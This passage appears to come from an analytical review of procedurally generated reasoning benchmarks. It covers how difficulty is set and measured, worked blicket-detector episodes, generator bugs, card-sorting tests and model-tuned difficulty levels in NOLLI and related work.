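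Random noise makes some of the feedback wrong. With reliable feedback, one observation that contradicts a theory is enough to disprove it. If 20% of readings are wrong, the solver has to repeat the observation, and the majority result of five readings will still be wrong about 6% of the time.

In some tasks, a hidden rule changes without notice after a certain number of successes, called the switch point. The switch point affects difficulty, but it is not obvious whether a late or an early switch is harder. A late switch gives the solver more evidence for the old rule and so more reason to keep following it, while an early switch may come before the solver has learned the old rule. Noise makes both harder, because an unexpected failure could come from a bad reading or a new rule.

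A generator can also set several parameters from a single number. *Reasoning Core* (2026) describes a collection of tasks in which one number controls proof depth, the number of variables and the length of plans. A proof can't have 3.4 steps, so the program rounds at random. It would round 3.4 to three 60% of the time and to four 40% of the time.

### New instances and correct answers

The more possible instances a task has, the better fresh ones protect against memorisation. Srivastava and colleagues say that each of their tasks has more than 10^15. If all instances are equally likely, a model trained on 10^12 problems from one of these tasks would have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of having already seen a new problem.

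This covers only exact copies. Srivastava and colleagues regard learning a general method from similar problems as genuine learning, which is reasonable if the test is meant to measure that method. But a model may also learn patterns specific to one generator. *The Bicameral Model* (2026) reports a system that solved 93% of fresh puzzles from the generator it had trained on, but only 65% of the puzzles from ZebraLogic.

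Programs that generate tasks can also store wrong answers or score answers incorrectly. Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026), in a later paper also called *Reasoning Core*, audited two other collections and confirmed serious defects in 13 of Reasoning Gym's 105 tasks and in nine generators from the SynLogic library. One Reasoning Gym scoring program gave full marks to any answer that wasn't blank. One SynLogic generator filled a grid with numbers, then placed random "greater than" and "less than" signs between cells regardless of the numbers. With the default four signs, the stored answer satisfies all of them in only one puzzle out of 16.

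Sileo and colleagues develop a rival collection and acknowledge that their audit was neither independent nor blinded, but others can easily verify bugs this specific. These bugs don't make generators worse than human authors, whose answer keys also contain many errors. A bug in a generator can spoil every instance of a task, though a single fix can repair them all. Rescoring with a second program is a good safeguard. Deveci and colleagues did this with a separately written engine, and no overall score changed by more than 0.1 percentage points.

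### Reasoning Gym on easy and hard settings

Reasoning Gym's tasks range from algebra and geometry to graphs, code and games. Stojanovski and colleagues built it mainly for training models, but it also works as a test suite. They distinguish three kinds of setting. Difficulty parameters control how hard a task is, such as by changing the number of points in a graph. Structural parameters control properties such as the depth of a proof, and stylistic parameters change only the presentation, such as variable names.

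The study tested models on an easy and a hard version of each task. Lists to sort grew from 3–10 words to 25–50. Logic grids went from 4 by 4 to 5 by 5, which multiplies the number of arrangements by 75,000. On the hard versions, o3-mini averaged 63.5%, DeepSeek-R1 59.5%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40.3% and Gemma 3 27B 20.3%. All four models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores illustrate the design but don't measure the limits of current models. The accuracy of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 fell most in four categories.

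| Category | Fall from easy to hard, o3-mini (points) | Fall from easy to hard, DeepSeek-R1 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 71.9 | 61.8 |
| Graphs | 33.8 | 29.6 |
| Geometry | 33.1 | 11.8 |
| Algorithms | 25.6 | 27.9 |

Stojanovski and colleagues conclude that the models' skills are shallow and may consist of solution templates. The drops in accuracy alone can't establish that, because a model with the same skill would fail more often on longer problems. One task asks for every number in a square grid, in spiral order, and the largest grid grows from 100 numbers to 2,500. A model that copies each number correctly 99.9% of the time would get the whole answer right 90% of the time at the smaller size and 8% at the larger. The steepest drop, in code, is also based on only two generators.

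The hard version of a task is not always harder, and the label is only a prediction until models have been tested on that version. The small Sudoku puzzles have 8 to 12 blank cells on the easy setting but only 6 to 10 on the hard one, and the full-size puzzles have the same range on both. Three tasks have nothing to adjust, including a version of the blicket task, where the solver works out which objects set off a detector.

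### What a curve adds to a score

Lin and colleagues grouped their puzzles by number of arrangements. The table gives the percentage that each model solved.

| Model | All | Under 1,000 | 1,000 to 1 million | 1 million to 10 billion | Over 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 81.0 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 78.0 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.7 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 73.5 | 28.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 20.1 | 58.8 | 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
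| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.8 | 39.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Overall, o1 beats R1 by 2.3 points, or 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be chance. On the 200 largest puzzles, the gap is 14 points, or 3.0 standard errors. R1 scores slightly higher on the two easier groups, which narrows the overall gap. The comparison does favour o1, because Lin and colleagues ran o1 three times and kept the best result. For comparing the two weaker models, the smallest puzzles are the informative ones, because neither model solves any of the largest. The discriminating range, the settings at which the compared models get clearly different scores, therefore depends on the models, and a tester with a generator can generate puzzles in that range.

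Tasks with adjustable difficulty can also extend a benchmark's range. In *From Natural Language to Exact Cover*, Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues (2026) report that the top score on ZebraLogic's leaderboard was 91.7% by June 2026. They used the same recipe to make 400 larger puzzles, the largest of which have 8 houses and 10 attributes and allow about 10^46 arrangements. The open models they tested without tools were all fairly small, and none solved more than 1.25% of these puzzles. This was partly because each answer was limited to about 30,000 tokens (word fragments), and gpt-oss-20b reached that limit on every puzzle before giving a solution. When the same model only had to translate the clues for a solver program, it got 84.75% right. The increase in size was too large to separate the models working alone, and sizes in between would have been more useful.

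Smaller steps between levels can still produce a decline in newer models' success rates. On ArgGYM, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on 57.5% of tasks in the first five of 15 levels and 35.0% in the last five. Qwen3.8 27B fell from 50.0% to 28.7%. Deveci and colleagues describe the later levels as structurally richer and do not claim to have calibrated their difficulty.

A curve can also expose results that need checking. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5 on 21 kinds of puzzle at four levels of difficulty, with five instances at each level. GPT-5 solved 14 of the 20 instances of Range and 14 of the 20 instances of Solo. As the levels rose, it solved 5, 5, 4 and 0 on Range, which is the expected pattern, but 5, 0, 5 and 4 on Solo. It would be strange for a model to fail every second-level puzzle and then solve nine of the ten harder ones. GPT-5's answers at the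 second level were also unusually short, so the prompt, the scoring or the difficulty labels may be at fault. Chance also plays a part with only five instances per level, because a model that solves 45% of such puzzles will fail all five about once in 20 tries.

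## Worked example: a hidden rule that changes partway

The Extended Blicket Benchmark is a small task whose difficulty parameters include the number of objects, the complexity of the rule, random noise and the switch point. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) varied these settings over a long series of runs. They found that turning up several of the settings had effects other than making the task harder.

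The task comes from developmental psychology. A detector lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on it, and a child has to find out which objects are blickets. In the AI version, a language model places objects on the detector or removes them, one at a time, and is told after each move whether the detector is on. It must then name the blickets and say whether the rule is conjunctive, meaning all the blickets must be on the detector to light it, or disjunctive, meaning any one of them is enough. The model gets credit only if both parts of its answer are right.

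The prompt describes these two kinds of rule and gives no hint that the rule might change. In the main version of the task, the rule changes without notice once the detector has come on N times, and from then on only the new rule counts as correct.

Alderete and colleagues compared three agents, all built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. The plain agent gets only the task description. The guided agent also gets a plan with four stages: test single objects, test combinations, review the evidence and verify the conclusion. The monitored agent has the same plan, and a smaller model checks its moves. If the smaller model flags a reliable rule as no longer working, the program adds a new stage to the plan and sends the agent a message that the rule appears to have changed. Other monitors check for lack of progress, effects of placement order and random failures.

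### How many rules are possible

With n objects, there are 2^n − 1 ways to choose a set of at least one blicket. Each set can follow either kind of rule, which makes 2(2^n − 1) combinations. But if there is only one blicket, "all of them" and "any of them" describe the same behaviour, so n of these combinations are duplicates. The number of rules that an experiment could tell apart is therefore

2(2^n − 1) − n

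That is 11 for three objects, 26 for four and 57 for five.

### One episode, move by move

The illustrative episode below has five objects and a switch point of 3. It uses the paper's example rules, which are A and B together before the change and C alone after it. The last column counts how many of the 57 rules fit the evidence. From move 8 on, the count excludes everything the agent saw earlier.

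| Move | Objects on the detector | Detector | Activations so far | Rules that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Place A | A | off | 0 | 41 |
| 2. Place B | A, B | on | 1 | 9 |
| 3. Remove A | B | off | 1 | 1 |
| 4. Place A | A, B | on | 2 | 1 |
| 5. Remove B | A | off | 2 | 1 |
| 6. Place B | A, B | on | 3 (rule changes) | 1 |
| 7. Remove B | A | off | 3 | 1 |
| 8. Place B | A, B | off | 3 | 32 |
| 9. Place C | A, B, C | on | 4 | 7 |
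| 10. Remove A | B, C | on | 5 | 5 |
| 11. Remove B | C | on | 6 | 4 |
| 12. Remove C | none | off | 6 | 4 |
| 13. Place D | D | off | 6 | 2 |
| 14. Place E | D, E | off | 6 | 1 |

The agent could be certain of the first rule after move 3, because A and B each fail alone but work together, and only one of the 57 rules allows that. It doesn't need to rule out a larger set, such as A, B and C, because A and B have just turned the detector on without C. Alderete and colleagues say that the agent must still do this in a similar example.

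Moves 4 to 6 only repeat the test, and the third activation changes the rule. An agent that answers at this point will name A and B and get no credit. Move 7 doesn't reveal the change, since A alone never worked. At move 8, A and B fail together. No single rule now fits everything the agent has seen, so it has to discard the earlier evidence and start again. C turns the detector on at move 9, the next two moves show that A and B aren't needed, and the last two rule out D and E as alternatives.

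The expected answer is "disjunctive, C". The answer "conjunctive, C" describes the same behaviour, so no experiment could prove it wrong, but it would be scored as incorrect because the label differs. This can't have lowered scores much, because the agents rarely got this version wrong once they had seen the new rule at work.

### More objects

In pilot runs with three objects, every agent solved the ordinary tasks, in which the rule stays the same. Alderete and colleagues therefore moved to five objects. This multiplied the number of possible rules by five, but all three agents still scored 100% on the ordinary tasks.

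As with logic-grid puzzles, the number of possibilities makes the task look much harder than it is. In a simple method, the agent first tests each object alone. If any turn the detector on, those are the blickets. If none do, the agent puts all the objects on the detector and takes them off one at a time, putting back each one whose removal turns it off. This takes about two tests per object, so around six for three objects and ten for five. Ten objects would allow 2,036 rules but need only about 20 tests.

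The limit on moves is not very tight either. Five objects make only 32 combinations, and an agent that changes one object at a time can visit them all in 31 moves. Alderete and colleagues allow 75 moves, though they say this is too few to try every combination. In a later run, cutting the limit to 50 did not significantly change how often agents worked out the new rule once they had made the detector work again.

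Adding objects did not clearly make the changing rule harder either. According to the paper's appendix, the monitored agent solved 19 of 24 three-object episodes in which the rule changed, and 94 of 106 five-object ones. The comparison is rough because the team kept revising the agents and the task between runs. The extra objects did allow more complicated rules.

### Why raw accuracy misleads

An episode with a hidden change can end in three ways. If the detector comes on fewer than N times, the rule never changes, and the agent's answer was right every time. If it comes on exactly N times, the rule changes at the last activation, and the agent names the old rule, so its answer is always wrong. The agent is certain to have seen the new rule at work only if the detector comes on more than N times. Alderete and colleagues call these episodes "reasoning-eligible" and calculate a separate accuracy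 for them.

The table covers 110 episodes per agent with N set to 3 and an easy rule after the change, such as C alone.

| Agent | Fewer than 3 activations (all right) | Exactly 3 (all wrong) | More than 3, right | More than 3, wrong | Raw accuracy | Eligible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 17 | 12 | 79 | 2 | 87.3% | 97.5% |
| Guided | 11 | 24 | 74 | 1 | 77.3% | 98.7% |
| Monitored | 4 | 10 | 94 | 2 | 89.1% | 97.9% |

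The guided agent's raw accuracy is ten points lower than the plain agent's. The whole gap comes from episodes that ended at exactly three activations, which happened to the guided agent twice as often. Among eligible episodes, all three agents score about the same, close to the maximum.

Raw accuracy is also unstable. The plain agent scored 76.7%, 93.3% and 90.0% in three batches with the same settings, mainly because the share of episodes that stopped at exactly three activations fell from 23% to 7% and then 6%.

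### A harder rule after the change

To separate the agents, Alderete and colleagues tried three harder rules for the second part of the episode: C and D; A and C; and C, D and E. Only the third rule separated the agents, and the team then ran it with 50 episodes per agent.

| Agent | Rule never changed (all right) | Exactly N activations (all wrong) | Eligible, right | Eligible, wrong | Raw accuracy | Eligible accuracy |
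|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 13 | 7 | 22 | 8 | 70% | 73.3% |
| Guided | 3 | 14 | 31 | 2 | 68% | 93.9% |
| Monitored | 4 | 3 | 41 | 2 | 90% | 95.3% |

Alderete and colleagues explain the plain agent's trouble as a search problem, since five objects can form ten triples. But five objects also form ten pairs, and the pairs didn't separate the agents.

The wrong answers suggest a different cause, since all eight of the plain agent's eligible errors named all five objects. Suppose that the agent in the illustration has just seen A and B fail at move 8. It adds C and then D, and the detector stays off. It adds E, and the detector comes on. Sixteen rules now fit, including "all five". The agent can settle the question in five more moves. It takes off A and then B, and the detector stays on. It takes off C, and the detector goes off. It puts C back and takes off D, and the detector goes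 off again. An agent that stops as soon as the detector comes on might well answer "all five", as the plain agent did in its errors. The full episode takes 16 moves, only two more than with the easy rule, so the triple seems mainly to test whether an agent keeps checking an answer that already works.

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar habit in eleven models trying to discover a hidden rule about sets of three numbers. The models often proposed sets that fitted their current guess, even when sets that broke it would have been more informative. Prompts that encouraged them to look for counterexamples raised the models' average success rate from 42% to 56%. The guided agent's plan has a verification stage for this kind of check, which may be why that agent did better than the plain one.

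The evidence for the gap is not strong. The difference between 22 out of 30 and 31 out of 33 has a p-value of 0.038, so chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 26. One more right answer from the plain agent would have raised the p-value to about 0.07.

The episodes that eligible accuracy leaves out are also a problem. Alderete and colleagues credit the plan with 94% of the improvement in eligible accuracy and say that the monitors' contribution is to stop agents from answering at exactly N activations. The guided agent did this in 14 episodes and the monitored agent in three, which supports the second claim. But the paper describes these as episodes in which the agent saw no evidence of the change, and a monitor that looks for a broken rule can't react without such evidence. Perhaps the other monitors kept the agent exploring for longer. Or perhaps some guided agents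 saw A and B fail and answered "A and B" anyway. The definition allows this because it counts activations, and a failed test is not an activation. Such an agent would have failed to revise its belief, which is the ability being tested.

Across all episodes in which the rule changed, the plain agent solved 22 of 37 (59%), the guided agent 31 of 47 (66%) and the monitored agent 41 of 46 (89%). On this measure, the monitors account for most of the improvement and the plan for about a fifth. The monitored agent also has help with the hardest part of the task, since it receives a message that the rule appears to have changed.

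### A later switch

Alderete and colleagues tested whether a later switch is harder, using the easy second rule and 50 episodes per agent at each setting.

| Agent | Raw accuracy, N = 3 | Eligible episodes, N = 3 | Raw accuracy, N = 5 | Eligible episodes, N = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90% | 38 | 100% | 3 |
| Guided | 82% | 34 | 90% | 4 |
| Monitored | 88% | 45 | 84% | 19 |

With N at 5, the plain agent got a perfect score because it almost always answered before the rule changed. An earlier run had shown that it tends to stop at about four activations. The monitored agent explored more, encountered the rule change more often and scored lowest, 16 points below the plain agent (p ≈ 0.006). Raw accuracy at this setting therefore reliably favors the agent that avoided the change.

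All 26 eligible episodes at N = 5 ended in a correct answer, so there is no sign that the agents found a longer-established rule harder to give up. The comparison is limited because only unusually persistent runs got that far, and Alderete and colleagues describe the higher switch point as a filter on how long agents explore.

A good reasoner can easily answer before the rule changes. The agent in the illustration could be sure of the first rule after one activation, and if it had answered then, it would have been right at any switch point above 1. A designer could avoid this by changing the rule at a fixed move and making every agent continue for a set number of moves afterwards.

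### Noise and placement order

In the noisy version, the rule stays the same but the right objects turn the detector on only 70% of the time. The plain and guided agents each solved 23 of 30 episodes, and the monitored agent solved 22. Noise made the task harder for all three agents but did not produce a clear difference between their scores.

The noise works in only one direction, since the wrong objects never turn the detector on. An agent that tests the right pair once will miss it 30% of the time, and testing twice reduces that to 9%. The monitor for random failures fired in 77% of the noisy episodes, but detecting the problem didn't help because the plan had no method for deciding how many repeats were enough.

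In the order-sensitive version, A and B work only if the agent places A first. The paper contradicts itself about how the number of objects affects difficulty. Its discussion describes this version as trivial with few objects and intractable with more. But its table of runs lists the five-object version as "at ceiling", and in a later run with four objects and 100 moves, the plain agent solved 20% of episodes and the monitored agent 30%. Five objects allow 20 ordered pairs and four allow only 12, so the four-object version should be easier.

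The appendix doesn't resolve this conflict. According to it, the team moved from three to five objects because scores on the ordinary tasks had hit the ceiling, and tried limits of 75, 100 and 125 moves on the order-sensitive version. A software bug affected that version in the three-object pilots, but neither of the conflicting results comes from those pilots. The answer format might explain the difference. Agents have to identify the blickets and the type of rule but not the order, so an agent that happened to place A first could score full marks without noticing that order matters. A change to the task or its scoring between the two runs could then have produced the drop. Until someone explains the difference, these results aren't reliable evidence of how object count affects the order-sensitive task.

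### Does the benchmark resist saturation?

Alderete and colleagues argue that the benchmark has a difficulty hierarchy that "resists the saturation problem plaguing many static benchmarks". Models score at the ceiling on the ordinary rules and the easy changed rule, but the triple is harder. Testers can keep adding objects, harder rules and later switches as models improve.

The hierarchy is real but limited. A small change to one rule lowered the plain agent's score from 97.5% to 73.3% on eligible episodes, without anyone writing new questions. But of the three settings suggested for increasing difficulty, only rule complexity distinguished between the agents' reasoning. Adding objects left scores on the ordinary tasks at 100%, and switching the rule later mostly changed which agents encountered the problem.

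The larger gap in the argument is that saturation concerns differences between models, but every agent here used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its main model. The results compare three ways of prompting and supporting that model, so they can't show whether the benchmark would distinguish it from its successors. The best agent already solved 41 of 43 eligible episodes at the hardest setting. A tester would need nearly 600 such episodes per model to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between a model that solves 95% of them and one that solves 98%.

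The team also kept revising both the tasks and the agents, and adopted eligible accuracy only after finding the problem with exactly N activations in an early run. That is a reasonable way to develop a test, but a setting chosen because it separated these three agents may not separate others. Alderete and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single model family and small samples, and that they may have fitted the agents to the benchmark, but they point out that the same effort failed to improve results on the noisy and order-sensitive versions.

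In a related experiment, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, 2026) compared six models using a detector with four objects, two of them blickets, and a rule that never changed. The table shows how many of 24 trials each model got completely right.

| Model | "All of these" rule | "Any of these" rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 22 | 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 19 |
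| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 | 24 |
| o4-mini | 6 | 18 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 | 11 |

On the "all of these" rule, these models' results ranged from 1 to 22, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 never failed on such rules with five objects. The prompts may explain part of the difference. Alderete and colleagues describe both kinds of rule at the start. In the other study, the human participants learned of them only after exploring, and the models followed the same general procedure. Of the 51 people who could run their own tests on the "all of these" rule, 34 got everything right.

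GPT-5 scored close to the maximum, so stronger models could score only slightly higher on this version. The trials are also less informative than their number suggests, because Samiei and colleagues ran each of six blicket pairs four times with the models' randomness set to zero. They count 32 possible rules rather than the 26 given by the formula above, because they include the empty set and count each single-blicket rule twice.

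### Card-sorting tests

Psychologists have used a simpler task with a changing hidden rule since the 1940s. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person matches each card to one of four others by colour, shape or number and learns only whether the match was right. The rule then changes without notice. The person has to keep sorting cards, so they can't avoid the change by answering early.

Results for language models vary widely. *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (De Langis, Park et al., 2025) tested six open models without letting them reason step by step. The models got 27% to 44% of the cards right, compared with 25% for guessing and 70% to 80% for typical adults, and they did no better as a rule stayed in force for longer. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang et al., 2025) tested five leading models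 and changed the rule after eight right answers in a row. All except DeepSeek-R1 outperformed 120 human participants and came close to the best possible strategy. Both studies included models from 2024, so the difference in results probably has more to do with the choice of models and prompts than with the passage of time.

Most of the stronger models' errors came from applying the old rule. This doesn't by itself show inflexibility, because a perfect player would make the same kind of error. It has to get one card wrong to discover each change, and it then has two rules left to try and picks the wrong one half the time.

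In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) add a rule to a test that strong models have mastered. A model completes a rule with five right answers in a row, and its score for that rule is five divided by the number of guesses it needed. A model that makes one wrong guess when the rule changes scores 0.83, which is about the best anyone can expect. With three possible rules and cards described in text, eight of the ten models scored between 0.76 and 0.85. With background colour as a fourth possible rule, one of the eight, GLM-4.5V, fell from 0.77 to 0.31, while the other seven scored between 0.75 and 0.83, as close together as before.

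Showing the cards as pictures separated the models much better. On the four-rule version, Grok 4.1 Fast fell from 0.83 to 0.08, while GPT-5 fell from 0.82 to 0.79. But a model may do badly on pictures because it misreads the cards, so the gap is weaker evidence of how well it copes with a new rule.

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) moves the hidden change into a more practical setting. An agent handles scheduling requests with three groups of interchangeable tools, only one of which is reliable at a time. The reliable group changes silently at fixed turns, and each phase after the first lasts 25 turns. Some runs continue without a change as a control. This design avoids the blicket task's problem with early answers. The table gives the share of turns in which the agent completed its task, averaged over 16 runs.

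| Model | No change | Change to a group that was never reliable before | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 87% | 11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 66% | 28 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 60% | 40 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 39% | 41 |

The control runs matter because Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite failed a fifth of its turns even without a change. GPT-5.5 held up best partly by calling several groups at once, which the completion score doesn't penalise. On Ye's stricter score, which rewards agents for calling only the reliable group, GPT-5.5 came third of four with 0.14. When the prompt told agents to reuse whatever had last worked and to switch groups after a failure, GPT-5.5 rose to first place with 0.86, while MiMo-V2.5 only moved from 0.13 to 0.15.

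## The case for setting difficulty by measured performance

In the blicket experiments, adding objects left scores at 100%, and a later rule change raised one agent's score instead of lowering it. Supporters of a third approach say that designers should define difficulty by how models perform rather than guess which settings are hard. The designer still needs a generator, but tests each setting on a chosen reference model and adjusts it until that model's accuracy reaches a target. A setting might count as hard, for example, if the reference model fails three times out of four.

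Setting difficulty by measured performance puts very different tasks on a common scale. Nobody can say how many blank Sudoku cells add as much difficulty as an extra layer of encryption, but a tester can find versions of both puzzles that the same reference model solves half the time. A target solve rate near 50% also makes the puzzles most informative about models of similar ability to the reference model.

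### Tuning puzzles to one model

The fullest example is *NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, August 2026), a set of logic puzzles. It has 15 puzzle types, from Sudoku and Minesweeper to ciphers and Korean family titles. Ten types exist in both English and Korean and five only in Korean, which makes 25 tasks. Each task has 100 puzzles at each of three difficulty levels, for 7,500 puzzles in total. A program builds every puzzle from a seed, rejects any with more than one answer and marks responses by exact match.

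The reference model is Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which the team chose because it reasons fairly well and is cheap enough to test repeatedly. The target accuracies are 75% for Easy, 50% for Medium and 25% for Hard, each plus or minus 10 points. For each task, the team picks initial settings, tries a range of values, tests the reference model on 100 puzzles per level and adjusts the settings. It stops when all three levels are within 10 points of their targets and neighbouring levels are at least 10 points apart. Without the second condition, an Easy level at 65% and a Medium level at 60% would both pass.

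For eight of the types, the Korean version is a plain translation, so the team tuned the English puzzles and used the same settings for the Korean ones. All 51 levels that the team tuned directly fell within their bands, as the procedure requires. Three of the 24 levels with copied settings were too easy, by 2 to 7 points, so 72 of the 75 levels were within their bands.

New puzzles are a better test, because a loop that stops at the first acceptable result may stop on a lucky sample. Choi and colleagues generated 50 new puzzles for each of 24 levels. Scores stayed within the target band for 20 levels and missed it by at most 7 points for the other four. The levels kept their order of difficulty in all eight tasks. With samples this small, two or three levels would miss by chance even if every setting were exactly on target.

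Choi and colleagues selected settings, not individual puzzles, so they largely avoided the problem with Humanity's Last Exam, where first scores were low partly because its developers kept questions that models had failed.

### Harder without being bigger

The tuned settings often don't match the usual idea of a harder puzzle. In eight of the 15 puzzle types, the most obvious measure of size grows from Easy to Hard. In five it stays the same or changes irregularly, and in two it shrinks. The table shows five types, with the reference model's accuracy at each level.

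| Puzzle | Change from Easy to Hard | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty or innocent (English) | 9 suspects become 14, and the clues roughly triple | 79% | 53% | 17% |
| Sudoku (English) | 41 given digits become 33 on the same grid | 81% | 52% | 23% |
| Dates (Korean) | Questions needing the traditional 60-day cycle rise from 34% to 91% | 77% | 54% | 19% |
| Cipher (English) | Answers shrink from 20–24 letters to 6–10, and a second layer is added | 75% | 55% | 23% |
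| Kinship (Korean) | Steps between relatives fall from 4–5 to 2–3, and distracting remarks rise from 15 to 112 | 77% | 46% | 31% |

In the kinship puzzle, several people chat about a family photo. The model has to work out how two relatives are connected and choose the right Korean title from 26 candidates. The Hard version has a shorter chain of relations but surrounds it with far more small talk. It also asks more often about close relatives whose titles are easy to confuse, such as a father's elder and younger brothers. Accuracy fell from 77% to 31%, but the result doesn't show which change mattered most, because several were made at once.

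The Easy cipher shifts each letter by an amount that depends on a repeating keyword. The Hard cipher also rearranges the letters, which evidently adds more difficulty than its shorter text removes. The Hard text has 8 letters and the Easy text has 22. If only length mattered, a model that decodes each letter correctly 99% of the time would get the whole Hard text right in 92% of attempts and the whole Easy text right in 80%.

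Choi and colleagues reasonably conclude that size alone is an unreliable guide to difficulty, but their count of seven exceptions depends on which measure of size they treat as the obvious one. The Hard kinship puzzle has fewer steps but over seven times as many distracting remarks, so it is bigger if size means length of conversation. The team also chose which settings to change, so its results show that designers can make a puzzle harder without enlarging it, but not that enlarging it doesn't work. Every setting in the table is still structural, and designers use measurement to choose its value and label the resulting difficulty.

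### What an average can hide

A target accuracy doesn't show how difficulty varies within a level. A model may score 50% because it has an even chance of solving each puzzle, or because half are trivial and half are impossible.

The date puzzles look closer to the second case. If a model always solved the questions that don't need the 60-day cycle and solved 17% of those that do, it would score about 72%, 50% and 24% on the three levels. The reference model scored close to that, at 77%, 54% and 19%. The levels may differ mainly in their proportions of the two kinds of question, with neither kind getting harder. If so, a Medium puzzle gives, on average, only about a third as much information about the reference model as one the model has a 50% chance of solving.

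In a later check, Choi and colleagues deliberately mixed in easier puzzles to retune the Korean cipher for a different reference model, Qwen3.5-27B, which had solved none of the original puzzles. They replaced 80% of the Easy puzzles, 54% of the Medium ones and 27% of the Hard ones with puzzles that only required reversing the text. Qwen solved nearly all of the reversals, so its accuracy on the three levels was 75%, 53% and 25%. These accuracies met the targets, but they mostly reflect how many reversals the team put in each level.

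### Do the levels carry over to other models?

Difficulty levels tuned on one model are useful for comparing others only if those models also score lower on Hard than on Easy. Choi and colleagues tested 15 other models and excluded three that scored below 3% overall. For the remaining 12, accuracy fell at each step from Easy to Hard in 255 of 300 model-task pairs, or 85%. If the levels had no relation to a model's accuracy, its scores would fall in that order about one time in six. Allowing ties between levels raises the share to 94%.

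The team also retuned four tasks with each of two other reference models, Qwen3.5-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and tested all three reference models on the retuned tasks. The order of the levels held in seven of the eight cases. The table shows the four cases retuned with DeepSeek, and each cell lists accuracy on Easy, Medium and Hard.

| Task, tuned on DeepSeek | DeepSeek | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3.5-27B |
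|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect (English) | 70 / 57 / 23 | 90 / 75 / 32 | 88 / 68 / 27 |
| Dates (Korean) | 65 / 42 / 29 | 77 / 54 / 43 | 67 / 37 / 21 |
| Cipher (English) | 82 / 55 / 21 | 73 / 11 / 6 | 47 / 15 / 14 |
| Cipher (Korean) | 73 / 60 / 20 | 98 / 95 / 35 | 11 / 18 / 0 |

The order of difficulty fails only for Qwen on the Korean cipher, where it scored higher on Medium than on Easy. The percentages carry over between models much less well than the order does. Puzzles that DeepSeek solves 60% of the time are nearly trivial for Gemini and mostly beyond Qwen. But Gemini is not always stronger than DeepSeek. On the English cipher's Medium level, Gemini scores 11% and DeepSeek scores 55%.

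Choi and colleagues accept this and claim only "ordinal, not absolute, transfer". They freeze the settings within each version of the benchmark, so the difficulty labels keep their meaning even as newer models score higher. GPT-5.5, for example, already averages 84.9% across all the tasks.

### Letting a model choose the settings

Tuning 51 levels this way takes many rounds of testing. In *Automating Benchmark Design*, Dsouza, Vishwakarma and colleagues (2025) gave the job to a second AI model, the designer. The designer reads a description of the task, a list of settings and a target accuracy, and proposes a value for each setting. A program generates a small batch of problems from those values, and the reference model attempts them. The program then adds the settings and the measured accuracy to the designer's next prompt, and the designer proposes new values. After ten rounds, the program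 keeps the settings whose measured accuracy came closest to the target and uses them to generate a larger test.

The team used OpenAI's o4-mini as the reference and set target accuracies of 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. The three tasks were finding the operations that turn one number into another, tracking particles on a moving board, and handling simulated requests to an airline. The table shows how many percentage points o4-mini's accuracy on the larger test was from the target, averaged over the four targets. The baseline is a random search that keeps promising settings and tries variations on them.

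| Task | Random search | GPT-5 as designer | Claude Opus 4.1 as designer | Grok 4 as designer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 13.1 | 9.0 | 11.8 | 8.3 |
| Moving board | 8.4 | 5.3 | 7.4 | 5.0 |
| Airline | 21.3 | 13.2 | 7.7 | 10.3 |

Dsouza and colleagues describe this as a two- to fourfold improvement over the baselines. Against random search, the improvement is 1.1- to 2.8-fold, and the uncertainty is large because they ran each experiment only three times. The largest average miss, 13.2 points, is more than half the distance between the 25% and 50% targets.

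Part of the error comes from picking the best of ten noisy results. On the moving-board task, GPT-5's chosen settings missed the target by 0.4 points during the search but by 5.3 on the larger test. Anyone who tunes this way should therefore report accuracy on fresh problems, as Choi and colleagues did.

The method also needs people to write the generator and decide what it can vary. When Claude Opus 4.1 wrote the list of settings for the airline task, the misses at the easier levels reached 24 points, compared with 16 when people wrote it.

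### Mutating problems that models have solved

*BenchEvolver* (2026) removes the need for a fixed list of settings. It uses an AI model to turn programming problems that models already solve into harder ones. The model first changes the solution so that the old algorithm no longer works, then writes a matching problem statement and test inputs. Running the new solution on those inputs produces the correct outputs.

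The system next checks that the statement and the solution describe the same problem. Working from the statement alone, one model writes a slow but simple program and another works out the answers to the public examples. If their results disagree with the new solution, the system tries up to three repairs before discarding the problem. A panel of models then attempts each remaining problem four times, and the system keeps the problem only if the panel fails more often than it did on the original. The system also records what worked and what didn't to guide later changes.

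With GPT-5.4-mini making the changes, the system produced at least one accepted problem from 45 of 65 originals, and a separate AI model judged 97.7% of the accepted problems valid. A version that wrote the statement first succeeded on 29 of the 65, and 79.3% of its accepted problems were judged valid. Starting from the solution therefore seems to help, although human checks of validity would be stronger evidence than an AI model's judgments.

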